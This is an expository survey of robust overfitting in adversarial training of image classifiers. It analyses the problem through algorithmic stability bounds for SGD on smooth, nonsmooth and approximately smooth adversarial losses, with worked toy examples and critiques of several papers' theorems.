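# Algorithmic stability analyses of adversarial training and robust overfitting

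## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and algorithmic stability

A change that a person would hardly notice can make an ordinary image classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training makes neural networks harder to fool by training them on images that already contain such changes, recomputed at each step for the current network. It is among the strongest practical defenses against these attacks. But if training goes on long enough, the network keeps improving on attacked versions of its training images while getting worse on attacked versions of new ones. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting, and little of it occurs in ordinary training of deep networks.

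Several groups have tried to explain the decline with algorithmic stability, a tool from learning theory. Stability measures how much a trained model changes when one training example is replaced with another. If the model hardly changes, no single example had much influence on it, so its performance on the training set should be a fair guide to its performance on new data.

### The min-max problem and one step of training

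A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ predicts the label y of an input x. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss over n training examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside that average. They fix a set of allowed perturbations δ, usually all those whose size stays within an attack radius ε. The adversarial loss of an example is the largest loss over that set,

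h(θ; x, y) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y),

and adversarial training is the problem

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ h(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

The norm ‖·‖ determines what the radius limits. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it limits the change to each pixel separately. The usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, which lets every pixel change by up to eight levels on a 0-to-255 scale. Under the ℓ2 norm, the radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so if one pixel changes a lot, the others can change less.

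The inner maximization is the search for the worst perturbation. A deep network's loss is not concave in the input, so in practice an iterative attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution. With the CIFAR-10 settings from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 128 training images and give each a random starting perturbation within the attack radius.
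2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the perturbed image. Raise a pixel by 2/255 where the gradient is positive and lower it by 2/255 where it is negative.
3. If a pixel's perturbation has left the interval from −8/255 to 8/255, put it back at the nearer end. This is the projection. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has made ten moves.
4. Hold the perturbed images fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and update θ ← θ − α∇ℓ(θ; x + δ, y), where α is the step size, or learning rate.

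If a pixel starts at 3/255 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 5/255, then 7/255, and stops at the boundary, 8/255. This version is called sign-PGD because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because each update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

Step 4 treats δ as a constant, although the attack computed it from θ. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is continuously differentiable, its gradient at an exact maximizer gives a descent direction for the maximum loss. Neither condition holds here, because common network components have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximizers, so the justification is partly empirical. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the attack ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, and the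 adversarial loss fell steadily during training. Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unperturbed images after ordinary training.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, practitioners train for as long as their compute budget allows, because the test loss usually keeps falling with the training loss. Rice and colleagues found that training this long does harm in adversarial training. Their main CIFAR-10 runs last 200 epochs (passes over the training set), with a learning rate of 0.1 that they divide by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The robust test error of a Wide ResNet (the share of test images it misclassifies under a 10-step PGD attack) drops to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbs to 51.4% by the end of training. The robust training loss keeps falling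 throughout.

They found the same pattern on four datasets and under both norms. In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error at any checkpoint and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
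| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, radius unclear | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows deserve less weight than their size suggests. Rice and colleagues continued training released robust models rather than training networks from scratch. The error varied widely between epochs (the final ℓ∞ figure has a standard deviation of almost nine points), and the paper gives the ℓ2 radius as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. The CIFAR and SVHN rows come from complete runs with little noise.

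Robust overfitting seems to depend on training for long enough at a low enough learning rate, rather than on a sudden cut in the rate. On CIFAR-10, it starts right after the cut. But when the rate was lowered gradually, on a linear or cosine schedule, the robust test error still eventually rose. Its curves were smoother, but its lowest value was higher than with the sudden cut. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, the error began to rise before any cut, in the ℓ2 case after the ninth epoch.

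Robust overfitting also appeared with a one-step attack, which takes less compute than PGD, and with TRADES, a method that balances standard error against robust error. Wider networks had lower robust test error, but at every width the final model was clearly worse than the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting, and none of them alone beat early stopping.

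Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with catastrophic overfitting, which can occur when training uses a one-step attack. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to withstand only that weak attack, so testing it with a stronger attack on the training images reveals the failure. In robust overfitting, training and testing use the same attack, and evaluating the network on the training set does not reveal the problem.

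The decline is also specific to attacked inputs. Error on unperturbed test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, between the best checkpoint and the end of the main CIFAR-10 run. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the test images on which a network resists attacks at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The last checkpoint still classifies these images correctly when they are unperturbed, but its accuracy on them drops sharply as the perturbation grows, to nearly zero at the full attack radius.

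Later work has reproduced the basic finding. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, did so on the same four datasets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports it for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD and tested with a 20-step attack. Robust test accuracy rises sharply after the cut at epoch 100 and then drops. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods across 229 models and seven datasets and found that adversarial training improves robustness but widens the gap between training and test performance. This supports a related but different claim, since a large gap is not the same as a late decline.

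### Stability and the exchange of one example

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) defines the robust generalization gap as the expected adversarial loss on new data minus the average adversarial loss on the training data. Many theories bound such gaps by measuring how rich the whole class of possible models is. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, instead analyze only how the learning algorithm uses its data. One of their examples is the nearest-neighbor rule, which labels a point by the training examples closest to it. Its class of functions is infinitely rich by the usual measure, so theories based on richness give no useful bound. But the rule is very stable, because each training example affects only nearby predictions.

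Their strongest notion is uniform stability. Take two training sets S and S′ that differ in a single example, and run the algorithm A on both. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant u if, for every such pair of sets and every test point z,

E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ u,

where the expectation runs over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order in which it visits the examples. This is the version of Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*. Bousquet and Elisseeff removed an example where Hardt's group replaces one, which changes the constant by a factor of two at most. Argument stability measures the same sensitivity on the parameters, as the distance ‖θ(S) − θ(S′)‖ between the two results. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space, then L times the argument stability is a valid u. The reverse fails, because two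 networks can have very different parameters and make the same predictions.

Stability bounds the expected gap by a short argument. Let S consist of z₁, …, zₙ, let z′ be one more independent draw from the same source, and write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the set S with z′ in place of zᵢ. The model A(S) has never met z′, so its expected test loss is E ℓ(A(S); z′). Its expected loss on its own i-th training example is E ℓ(A(S); zᵢ). Now exchange the names of zᵢ and z′. Both are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expectation keeps its value, but it now reads E ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′). Subtract, and average over i:

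expected gap = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S); z′) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′)].

Each term on the right compares two models on the same point, and the models' training sets differ in one example. Uniform stability bounds each term by u, so the expected gap is at most u.

The expected generalization gap equals the average effect of replacing one training example, so a stability bound is loose only when it uses a worst case instead of that average. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) ranks notions of stability by how much they average. Uniform stability takes the worst training set, the worst replacement and the worst test point. Data-dependent stability averages over training sets, and on-average stability, the quantity that equals the expected gap, also averages over the new example. A uniform bound can therefore be far too large for an algorithm that behaves well on typical data.

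The argument also uses no convexity, smoothness or other property of the loss, so it bounds the robust generalization gap when the adversarial loss h replaces ℓ. The properties of the loss matter only when computing u for a particular training algorithm.

### Hardt's bound for a convex, smooth loss

Hardt and colleagues computed it for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws one training example at each step and moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss. They assume that the loss is convex in θ and changes by at most L per unit of distance, so no gradient is longer than L. They also assume that the loss is smooth with constant β, meaning that the gradients at two parameter vectors differ by at most β times the distance between them. The step size α must be at most 2/β.

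We run SGD on S and on S′ from the same starting point, drawing examples from the same positions in the same order. We write d for the distance between the two parameter vectors at a given step, so d is zero at the start.

With probability 1 − 1/n the draw lands on an example that the two sets share. Both runs then step on the same loss from different points θ and θ′, with gradients g and g′. The new squared distance is

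d² − 2α⟨g − g′, θ − θ′⟩ + α²‖g − g′‖².

For a convex and smooth loss, the inner product in the middle is at least ‖g − g′‖²/β, so the new squared distance is at most d² − α(2/β − α)‖g − g′‖². This bound is no larger than d² when α ≤ 2/β, so an update on a shared example does not move the two runs apart. For example, with the quadratic loss βθ²/2, one update multiplies the distance by |1 − αβ|, which is at most 1 exactly when α ≤ 2/β.

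With probability 1/n the draw lands on the position where the sets differ. The two runs may then move in opposite directions, but neither moves farther than αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. Taking both cases together, the expected distance grows by at most 2αL/n per step. After T steps it is at most 2αLT/n, and multiplying by L once more turns this into a bound on the loss:

expected gap ≤ 2L²αT/n.

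In a toy case with L = 1, α = 0.01, T = 10,000 and n = 50,000 (the size of the CIFAR-10 training set), SGD draws the differing example T/n = 0.2 times on average. Each draw adds at most 0.02, so the expected gap is at most 0.004. With L and α fixed, the bound is proportional to T/n.

The factor 1/n arises only because the second case is rare. In the toy case, the bound is small only because 49,999 of 50,000 draws add no distance. If an update on a shared example could add even a little, the distance could grow at almost every step, and more data would not reduce that growth. The first case relies on smoothness, which the maximum in the adversarial loss can destroy. Stability explanations of robust overfitting start from this loss of smoothness.

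If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some μ > 0 everywhere, training steps on shared examples bring the two runs' parameters closer together. Hardt and colleagues then obtain a stability bound of 2L²/(μn), however long training lasts.

### Nonconvex losses and shrinking steps

Neural networks have nonconvex losses, so the first case fails even for ordinary training. Near a peak in the loss, the two runs may descend in different directions and move apart. Smoothness still limits each update to multiplying the distance between them by at most 1 + αβ, but this growth can compound at every step. With β = 1 and the toy case's constant step size of 0.01, the factor after 10,000 steps is 1.01 to the power 10,000, or about 10⁴³, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

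Hardt and colleagues rescue it with two devices. They let the step size fall at least as fast as c/t, where t counts the steps and c is a constant. And they use the fact that SGD usually works for a long while before it first draws the differing example, during which the two runs coincide. The chance of meeting that example within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and by the time the runs can separate, the steps have become small. For a loss between 0 and 1, the best choice of t₀ gives

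expected gap ≤ (1 + 1/(βc)) / (n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

With β = c = L = 1 and the toy values of T and n, the best t₀ is about 141 steps and the bound is about 0.006. This is similarly small to the convex bound, but it applies to a run with a much smaller total step size. The step sizes 1/t sum to roughly 10 over 10,000 steps, whereas the constant step size sums to 100.

Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain why the requirement is hard to avoid. The expansion factors multiply to roughly e raised to β times the sum of the step sizes. To keep that product from growing faster than a power of T, the sum can grow only like log T, which requires steps of order 1/t. Hardly anyone trains that way, because it is slow. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and it learned faster and reached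 higher accuracy with steps of order 1/√t. For some homogeneous networks, they prove a stability bound at that slower decay. Scaling all the weights of such a network by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor, so the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Large steps in the weights can then amount to steps of order 1/t in the direction. The proof applies to a particular family of losses and assumes noisy labels. It is still far from covering the schedule behind the CIFAR-10 results on robust overfitting, which holds the step size at 0.1 for 100 epochs.

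Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on ordinary training by comparing two networks trained with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the networks grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and it rose and fell with the generalization gap. The nonconvex bound is thus very loose, but the distance between the networks does seem relevant to generalization.

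### From a growing gap to a rising test error

All of these bounds concern the gap, whereas robust overfitting is a rise in test error. To connect the two, Xiao and colleagues split the excess risk, meaning the expected loss of the trained model on new data minus the lowest that any parameters could achieve. It has four parts:

- the generalization error, which is the gap between loss on new data and loss on the training set;
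- the optimization error, by which the model's training loss exceeds the lowest possible training loss;
- the lowest possible training loss minus the training loss of the ideal parameters, which is never positive;
- the training loss of the ideal parameters minus their loss on new data, which averages to zero over random training sets.

In expectation, the excess risk is at most the sum of the optimization error and the generalization error. Longer training usually lowers the optimization error but raises the bound on the generalization error.

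The toy case shows how the sum behaves. For a convex loss, a classical result that Hardt and colleagues use bounds the optimization error of the averaged parameters by D²/(2αT) + L²α/2, where D is the distance from the starting point to the best solution. The stability bound holds for the averaged parameters too. With D = 1:

| Steps T | Bound on optimization error | Bound on generalization error | Sum |
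|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.0004 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0055 | 0.04 | 0.046 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the bound on the gap grows tenfold while the bound on the total falls to a quarter. We should expect the gap to grow in any training run that is going well. The test loss rises only once the gap grows faster than the training loss falls, which in the toy case happens after 10,000 steps. The table contains only upper bounds, which can rise while the gap stays the same, so showing that the gap has to grow requires a lower bound or a measurement.

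Any explanation must also account for the CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, in which error on unperturbed test images fell by half a point over the same updates in which robust error rose by 8.2 points. Both figures come from the same sequence of parameter vectors, with the same n, T and step-size schedule. Xiao and colleagues note that the adversarial loss has the same constant L as the standard loss, so argument stability gives the same upper bound on both gaps. Argument stability can explain why adversarial training as a whole generalizes worse than ordinary training, if the maximum in the adversarial loss drives the parameters of the two runs farther apart. But the distance between parameters cannot by itself explain why one adversarially trained network gets worse under attack and slightly better without it.

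## The view that a nonsmooth loss makes training unstable

For a convex loss, smoothness keeps updates on shared examples from pushing apart two SGD runs whose training sets differ in one example. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, argue that this guarantee fails in adversarial training even when the standard loss is smooth, because the maximum over perturbations puts kinks in the loss, where the gradient jumps. Kinks alone can make SGD much less stable. They appear even in linear regression, so the argument does not depend on deep networks.

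### Kinks in linear regression

A linear model predicts x·θ, and its standard loss is (x·θ − y)². The gradient of this loss in θ changes steadily, so the loss is smooth with β = 2‖x‖². Now let an attacker add to x any δ of Euclidean length at most ε. The prediction error x·θ − y shifts by δ·θ, which can take any value from −ε‖θ‖ to ε‖θ‖. The attacker does best by pushing the error farther in the direction it already has, so the adversarial loss is

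h(θ; x, y) = (|x·θ − y| + ε‖θ‖)².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) generalizes this formula to other convex losses and other norms. Wherever x·θ ≠ y and θ ≠ 0, the gradient is

∇h = 2(|x·θ − y| + ε‖θ‖)(s x + ε θ/‖θ‖),

where s is the sign of x·θ − y. Two pieces of this expression can change abruptly. When θ crosses the surface x·θ = y, where the model fits the example exactly, s flips and the gradient jumps by 4ε‖θ‖‖x‖. When θ passes through zero, the unit vector θ/‖θ‖ reverses and the gradient jumps by 4ε|y|. Both jumps are proportional to the attack radius, and both disappear at ε = 0.

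With a single weight, x = y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the slope of h is −0.18 just to the left of θ = 1 and 0.22 just to the right. The jump of 0.4 matches the formula. The standard loss has slope zero at θ = 1. The kink is also the minimum of h, so gradient descent on this example moves toward it and then steps back and forth across it.

Xing and colleagues regard this kind of kink as one of two main sources of instability. Once a model fits a training example almost perfectly, the loss hardly changes with the input, so the attacker has no preferred direction and a tiny change in θ can reverse the attack's direction. This would explain instability that appears late in training, although they do not show that it happens in deep networks.

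The same mechanism operates in more complicated models. According to *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), the kinks lie where the worst-case input switches abruptly, and they sharpen as the attack radius grows. In linear regression, the worst-case input switches from one side of the ball around x to the other. If the loss were strongly concave in the input, the worst-case input would be unique and would move gradually with θ. The adversarial loss would then be smooth, as Xiao and colleagues note. But the squared loss is convex in the input, and a deep network's loss is not expected to be strongly concave.

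Under an ℓ∞ attack, the sum of the absolute weights, ‖θ‖₁, replaces ‖θ‖. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) points out that the loss then has a kink wherever any single weight crosses zero. Under an ℓ2 attack, the norm has a kink only where all the weights are zero, so Xing and colleagues expect ℓ∞ training to be less stable. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Rice and colleagues, robust error rose more late in training under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, but this is weak support because radii in different norms are not comparable.

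Smoothing the standard loss does not remove the kinks in the adversarial loss, because they appear even with the squared loss, which is already smooth. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020), makes this point and adds that the adversarial training loss fluctuates from step to step instead of falling steadily. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) also proves that the gradient of the adversarial loss can fail to be Lipschitz at some points, depending on the attack constraint.

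### What a kink does to two runs

After an update on a shared example, the squared distance between the two runs is d² − 2α⟨g − g′, θ − θ′⟩ + α²‖g − g′‖². Hardt's argument relies on the middle term to cancel the last one. This fails near a kink, because g − g′ stays large however close θ and θ′ are, while the inner product shrinks with the distance between them. In the one-weight example, if the two runs are at 0.9999 and 1.0001, one step with α = 0.01 moves them to about 1.0017 and 0.9979, nineteen times as far apart as before.

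With one weight, this does no lasting harm, since the runs keep crossing the kink and stay within about 0.004 of each other. In many dimensions, each update can separate them in a new direction, and the separations add up. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how far this can go. Convexity still guarantees that the inner product is never negative, even at a kink, so the middle term cannot add distance. The two gradients differ by at most 2L. An update on a shared example therefore adds at most 4α²L² to the squared distance, and T such updates add at most 4α²L²T. Taking the square root and adding the contribution of the differing example gives

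expected distance ≤ 2Lα√T + 4LαT/n.

The first term arises because the loss is nonsmooth, and it does not contain n. The second term has the same form as the bound for smooth losses.

In the toy case, α√T is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so the extra term is of order 1, while the entire smooth bound is 0.004. Bassily and colleagues also have a sharper version for runs shorter than one pass, in which the two runs probably coincide for a while before SGD first draws the differing example. This version multiplies the extra term by T/n, and with its constant of 4 the term comes to 0.8, which is still 200 times the smooth bound. A bound of 0.8 is also close to useless as a guarantee, because if the parameters stay in a ball of radius 1 and L = 1, no two of them can differ in loss by more than 2.

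Bassily and colleagues then use an example to prove that no better analysis can remove the extra term for convex nonsmooth losses in general.

1. Nearly every training example has the loss max{0, θ₁ − ν, …, θ_D − ν}, where ν is a tiny positive number. This loss is flat around the origin, so a run that starts there and sees only such examples never moves.
2. The other dataset contains one example with the loss −(θ₁ + … + θ_D)/K, where K is large. When SGD first draws it, every coordinate rises by α/K, which is just enough to exceed ν.
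3. All D coordinates now tie for the maximum. At a tie the gradient is not unique, and the proof lets the algorithm use the slope along one coordinate. The update lowers that coordinate by α, the next update lowers another, and so on.
4. After k of these updates, the run has moved a distance α along each of k perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras, it is about α√k from the run that never moved.

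The example needs at least min(T, 1/α²) dimensions, which is 10,000 in the toy case, and deep networks easily have that many parameters. Averaging the parameters over the run does not prevent the instability, but Bassily and colleagues acknowledge that a random initialization would, by keeping the run away from the region where the instability arises. They leave open whether some other example would be unstable even with a random initialization.

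The example also produces no generalization gap, although it proves that the parameters can be unstable. The two runs end far apart, but both have almost zero loss on both kinds of example, because lowering the coordinates cannot raise the maximum and K makes the other loss tiny.

### The bounds for adversarial training

The adversarial loss inherits convexity in θ from the standard loss, since a maximum of convex functions is convex, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance. The upper bound of Bassily's group therefore applies to it directly. This gives Xing and colleagues their upper bound on argument stability, of order

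Lα√T + LαT/n.

Their lower bound has the same form. For some attack radius and some convex, differentiable standard loss, two datasets that differ in one example lead adversarial training to parameters whose expected distance is at least of order

min(1, T/n) α√T + αT/n.

The proof adapts the example from Bassily's group, replacing the kink in the loss with the effect of the attack. The standard loss is a smooth approximation of max{0, θ₁ − x₁, …, θ_D − x_D}, and every input is the vector (ν, …, ν). When the coordinates tie, the attacker can raise the loss most by shifting a single coordinate of x. This breaks the tie, so the gradient points along that coordinate, and training begins the same sequence of perpendicular steps as in the original example.

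From this they conclude that adversarial training is less stable than standard training, because the bound for standard training on a smooth loss has no √T term. The conclusion is plausible, but the example does not quite support it. The construction requires ε < ν < α/K, where K is at least √D. For the attack to steer the update, the gradient of the standard loss has to turn from one coordinate axis to another within a distance of about ε. Its smoothness constant β must therefore be at least about 1/ε, which is more than K/α. The theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which is supposed to guarantee stable standard training at the same step size, requires β ≤ 2/α. With the toy values, β exceeds 10,000 and the limit is 200, so the standard loss is differentiable but far too sharply curved for the theorem to apply. A convincing comparison would need a lower bound for a standard loss that satisfies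 β ≤ 2/α.

Later work has described the result more broadly than the theorem allows. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues write in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* that this line of research revealed that SGD-based adversarial training "fails to exhibit uniform stability". The lower bound shows this for one specially built loss and a very small radius, and does not establish how unstable adversarial training is on an ordinary loss.

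Xing and colleagues also allow for an attack that misses the exact maximizer, as PGD does. Suppose it misses by at most Δε, and the gradient in θ changes by at most κ per unit of change in the input. Each update then contains an error of up to ακΔε in either run, and in the worst case these errors all push the runs apart. The upper bound gains a term of order

κΔε · αT.

This term grows in proportion to T, and more data does not shrink it. With κ = 1 and the toy values, it equals 100Δε, so it exceeds the kink term once the attack misses by more than about 0.01.

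Their evidence for this term is thin. In a simulated linear regression with 1,000 examples and an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, corrupting the attack raised the average generalization gap from 0.0854 to 0.0877. At a radius of 0.4, it rose from 0.0631 to 0.0681. The standard deviation over 100 repetitions was between 0.18 and 0.20, so the averages are uncertain by about 0.02, several times the larger increase. On CIFAR-10, they compared networks trained with a one-step attack and with five-step PGD. At similar robust training accuracy, the gap could be much larger with the one-step attack. But they tested each network with the attack used to train it, so the two gaps measure robustness to different attacks.

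For nonconvex losses, Xing and colleagues assume steps of at most c/t and derive an upper bound on the distance proportional to (T/n) raised to the power cκ/(cκ + 1). The corresponding bound for standard training is proportional to T raised to the same power, divided by n. With cκ = 1 and the toy values, and leaving out constants, the bound is about 0.45 for adversarial training and 0.002 for standard training. Xing and colleagues take this as a reason to train for fewer steps and connect it to the benefit of early stopping. However, their bound becomes small only when T is much smaller than n, which means stopping well before the end of the first pass. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, the best checkpoint came after about 100 passes.

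### Many tiny steps

The extra term depends on α√T, whereas progress in optimization depends on αT. Smaller steps and more of them can therefore reduce the first without reducing the second. With T = n² and α = n^(−3/2), both stability terms come to 1/√n:

α√T = n^(−3/2) · n = 1/√n, and αT/n = n^(−3/2) · n² / n = 1/√n.

The bound on the optimization error is also of order 1/√n, because its main term is proportional to 1/(αT) and αT = √n. So the excess risk shrinks at the rate 1/√n, which is the best rate any method can guarantee for convex losses.

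These bounds give the guarantee only if the number of steps T is at least of order n². The optimization error requires αT to be at least of order √n, and the kink term requires α√T to be at most of order 1/√n. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that √T must be at least of order n. Bassily and colleagues prove that varying the step size during training does not remove this requirement.

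For CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion updates on single images, with a step size of about 0.00000009. That is 50,000 passes over the training set, compared with the usual 200. Each update in adversarial training also requires computing a new attack. Both groups call the recipe impractical, and Xing and colleagues instead propose adding noise to the weights and inputs so that training rarely reaches a point where the loss is not differentiable.

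The recipe is odd as an account of overfitting, since it removes instability by training far longer. There is also a simpler method. Bassily and colleagues point out that a single pass of SGD already achieves the same rate on nonsmooth convex losses, by a classical argument that does not use stability. Each example is new when SGD draws it, so every update is an unbiased step on the expected loss over new data. If the toy run used 10,000 different examples once each, its averaged parameters would have an expected test loss within 0.010 of the best possible (with D = 1, as before), with or without kinks in the loss. The stability bound for a run of this length is still of order 1.

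So in the convex case, nonsmoothness can seriously harm the test loss only once training reuses examples. This is consistent with robust overfitting, which appears only after several passes over the data. But the stability bound is already useless during the first pass, before test performance has started to decline, so it cannot be used to predict when the decline will begin.

### The same bound at every attack radius

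Xiao and colleagues object that the bound, of order Lα√T + LαT/n, does not depend on the radius ε. They compare a radius close to zero, where adversarial training is almost the same as standard training and generalizes well, with a radius of 16/255, twice the usual one on CIFAR-10, where it generalizes very poorly. The bound is the same for both. In the toy case it is 0.004 for standard training and of order 1 for any positive radius, including one far too small to change a pixel by one brightness level.

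In the linear-regression example, the gradient jumps are 4ε‖θ‖‖x‖ and 4ε|y|, which shrink to zero with the radius ε. The proof for nonsmooth losses loses this dependence on ε because it ignores the size of the jump and uses 2L, the largest possible difference between two gradients, for every update.

In the analysis by Xing and colleagues, the constant L depends on the attack radius ε because the attack moves inputs to places where the loss may be steeper. For linear regression, their bound on L contains the factor (max‖xᵢ‖ + 2ε)², so the stability bound rises with ε. At ε = 0 this factor is still max‖xᵢ‖², so the term from the loss's nonsmoothness does not vanish. The term for inexact attacks does vanish at ε = 0, because the exact and approximate perturbations both lie within the attack radius, which limits Δε to at most 2ε.

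The lower bound of Xing and colleagues, which holds at a tiny radius, gives a better answer. If the standard loss can curve arbitrarily sharply, a tiny attack can cause the full instability, so no bound that goes to zero with ε can hold for every such loss. Getting such a bound requires limiting how fast the gradient changes with the input. Xiao and colleagues assume such a limit and obtain an extra term proportional to ε. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) likewise gives bounds that grow with the radius and cover standard training when the radius is zero. This reply defends the theorem of Xing and colleagues as a statement about the worst convex loss, but it does little to explain robust overfitting, which concerns particular networks at particular radii.

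Many ordinary networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so their standard loss has kinks even without an attack. If kinks alone were enough to cause overfitting, standard training of these networks should overfit too, but it rarely does. Xiao and colleagues cite work showing that the loss of a very wide network is nearly smooth despite its ReLUs, and Xing and colleagues replaced the ReLU's derivative with a smooth substitute in most of their CIFAR-10 experiments. Perhaps the kinks that an attack creates are larger than those of the ReLU, or training encounters them more often. The bound doesn't account for either possibility, because it includes neither the size of the kinks nor how often training encounters them.

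## The view that instability grows with the attack radius

In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao and colleagues include the size of the kinks in their bound. They use their limit on how fast the gradient changes with the input to prove that, at a kink, the gradient of the adversarial loss can jump by at most a constant times the attack radius ε.

### A limit on the size of the jumps

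The proof rests on a condition called approximate smoothness. A loss h is approximately smooth with constants β and η if, for any two parameter vectors θ and θ′,

‖∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ + η,

where ∇ is the gradient in the parameters. With η = 0 this is ordinary smoothness. With η > 0 the gradient may jump by up to η, however close θ and θ′ are. If no gradient is longer than L, the condition always holds with η = 2L, so it adds information only when η is smaller than that. Xiao and colleagues remark that optimization theorists have rarely used the condition, because it does not improve convergence rates. It does improve stability bounds.

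For the standard loss ℓ, they assume that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters and by at most L_z per unit of change in the input. (L_z is the constant κ from the bound of Xing and colleagues for inexact attacks.) The adversarial loss is then approximately smooth:

1. Fix a training example x. Let x₁ be the worst-case input for θ and x₂ the worst-case input for θ′. The two gradients to compare are ∇ℓ(θ; x₁) and ∇ℓ(θ′; x₂).
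2. Replace θ with θ′ and keep the input x₁. The gradient changes by at most β‖θ − θ′‖.
3. Now replace x₁ with x₂ and keep θ′. The gradient changes by at most L_z‖x₁ − x₂‖.
4. Both inputs lie within ε of x, so they lie within 2ε of each other.

Adding the two changes gives η = 2L_zε.

In the earlier example with one weight, x = y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the slope jumps by 0.4 at θ = 1. At that weight, for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, the slope of the standard loss changes by at most 2.4 per unit of input. The formula therefore allows a jump of up to 2 × 2.4 × 0.1 = 0.48, slightly more than the actual 0.4.

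L_z can be large for images, partly because it has to match the norm that limits the attack. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attack can change each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to ε, so the whole change can have a Euclidean length of up to √3,072 ≈ 55 times ε. L_z can therefore be up to 55 times the corresponding constant for Euclidean distance. It also has to hold for all parameters and inputs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a local version, which varies with θ, might be more useful, but they do not estimate L_z for any trained network.

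### The bound for convex losses

Suppose the standard loss is convex in θ, and compare two SGD runs whose training sets differ in one example. On a shared example, one run steps from θ using the input x₁ and the other steps from θ′ using x₂. If both used x₁, they would be stepping on the same convex, smooth loss, and by Hardt's argument the distance d between θ and θ′ would not grow. Using x₂ instead changes the gradient at θ′ by at most 2L_zε, so the update adds at most αη to the distance.

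Xiao and colleagues reach the same inequality by a longer route, which covers every convex, approximately smooth loss and requires α ≤ 1/β. The rest follows Hardt's proof. With probability 1 − 1/n the update adds at most αη, and with probability 1/n it adds at most 2αL. The expected distance grows by at most α(η + 2L/n) per step, and so

expected gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n) · Σα,

where Σα is the sum of the step sizes. At ε = 0 this is Hardt's bound.

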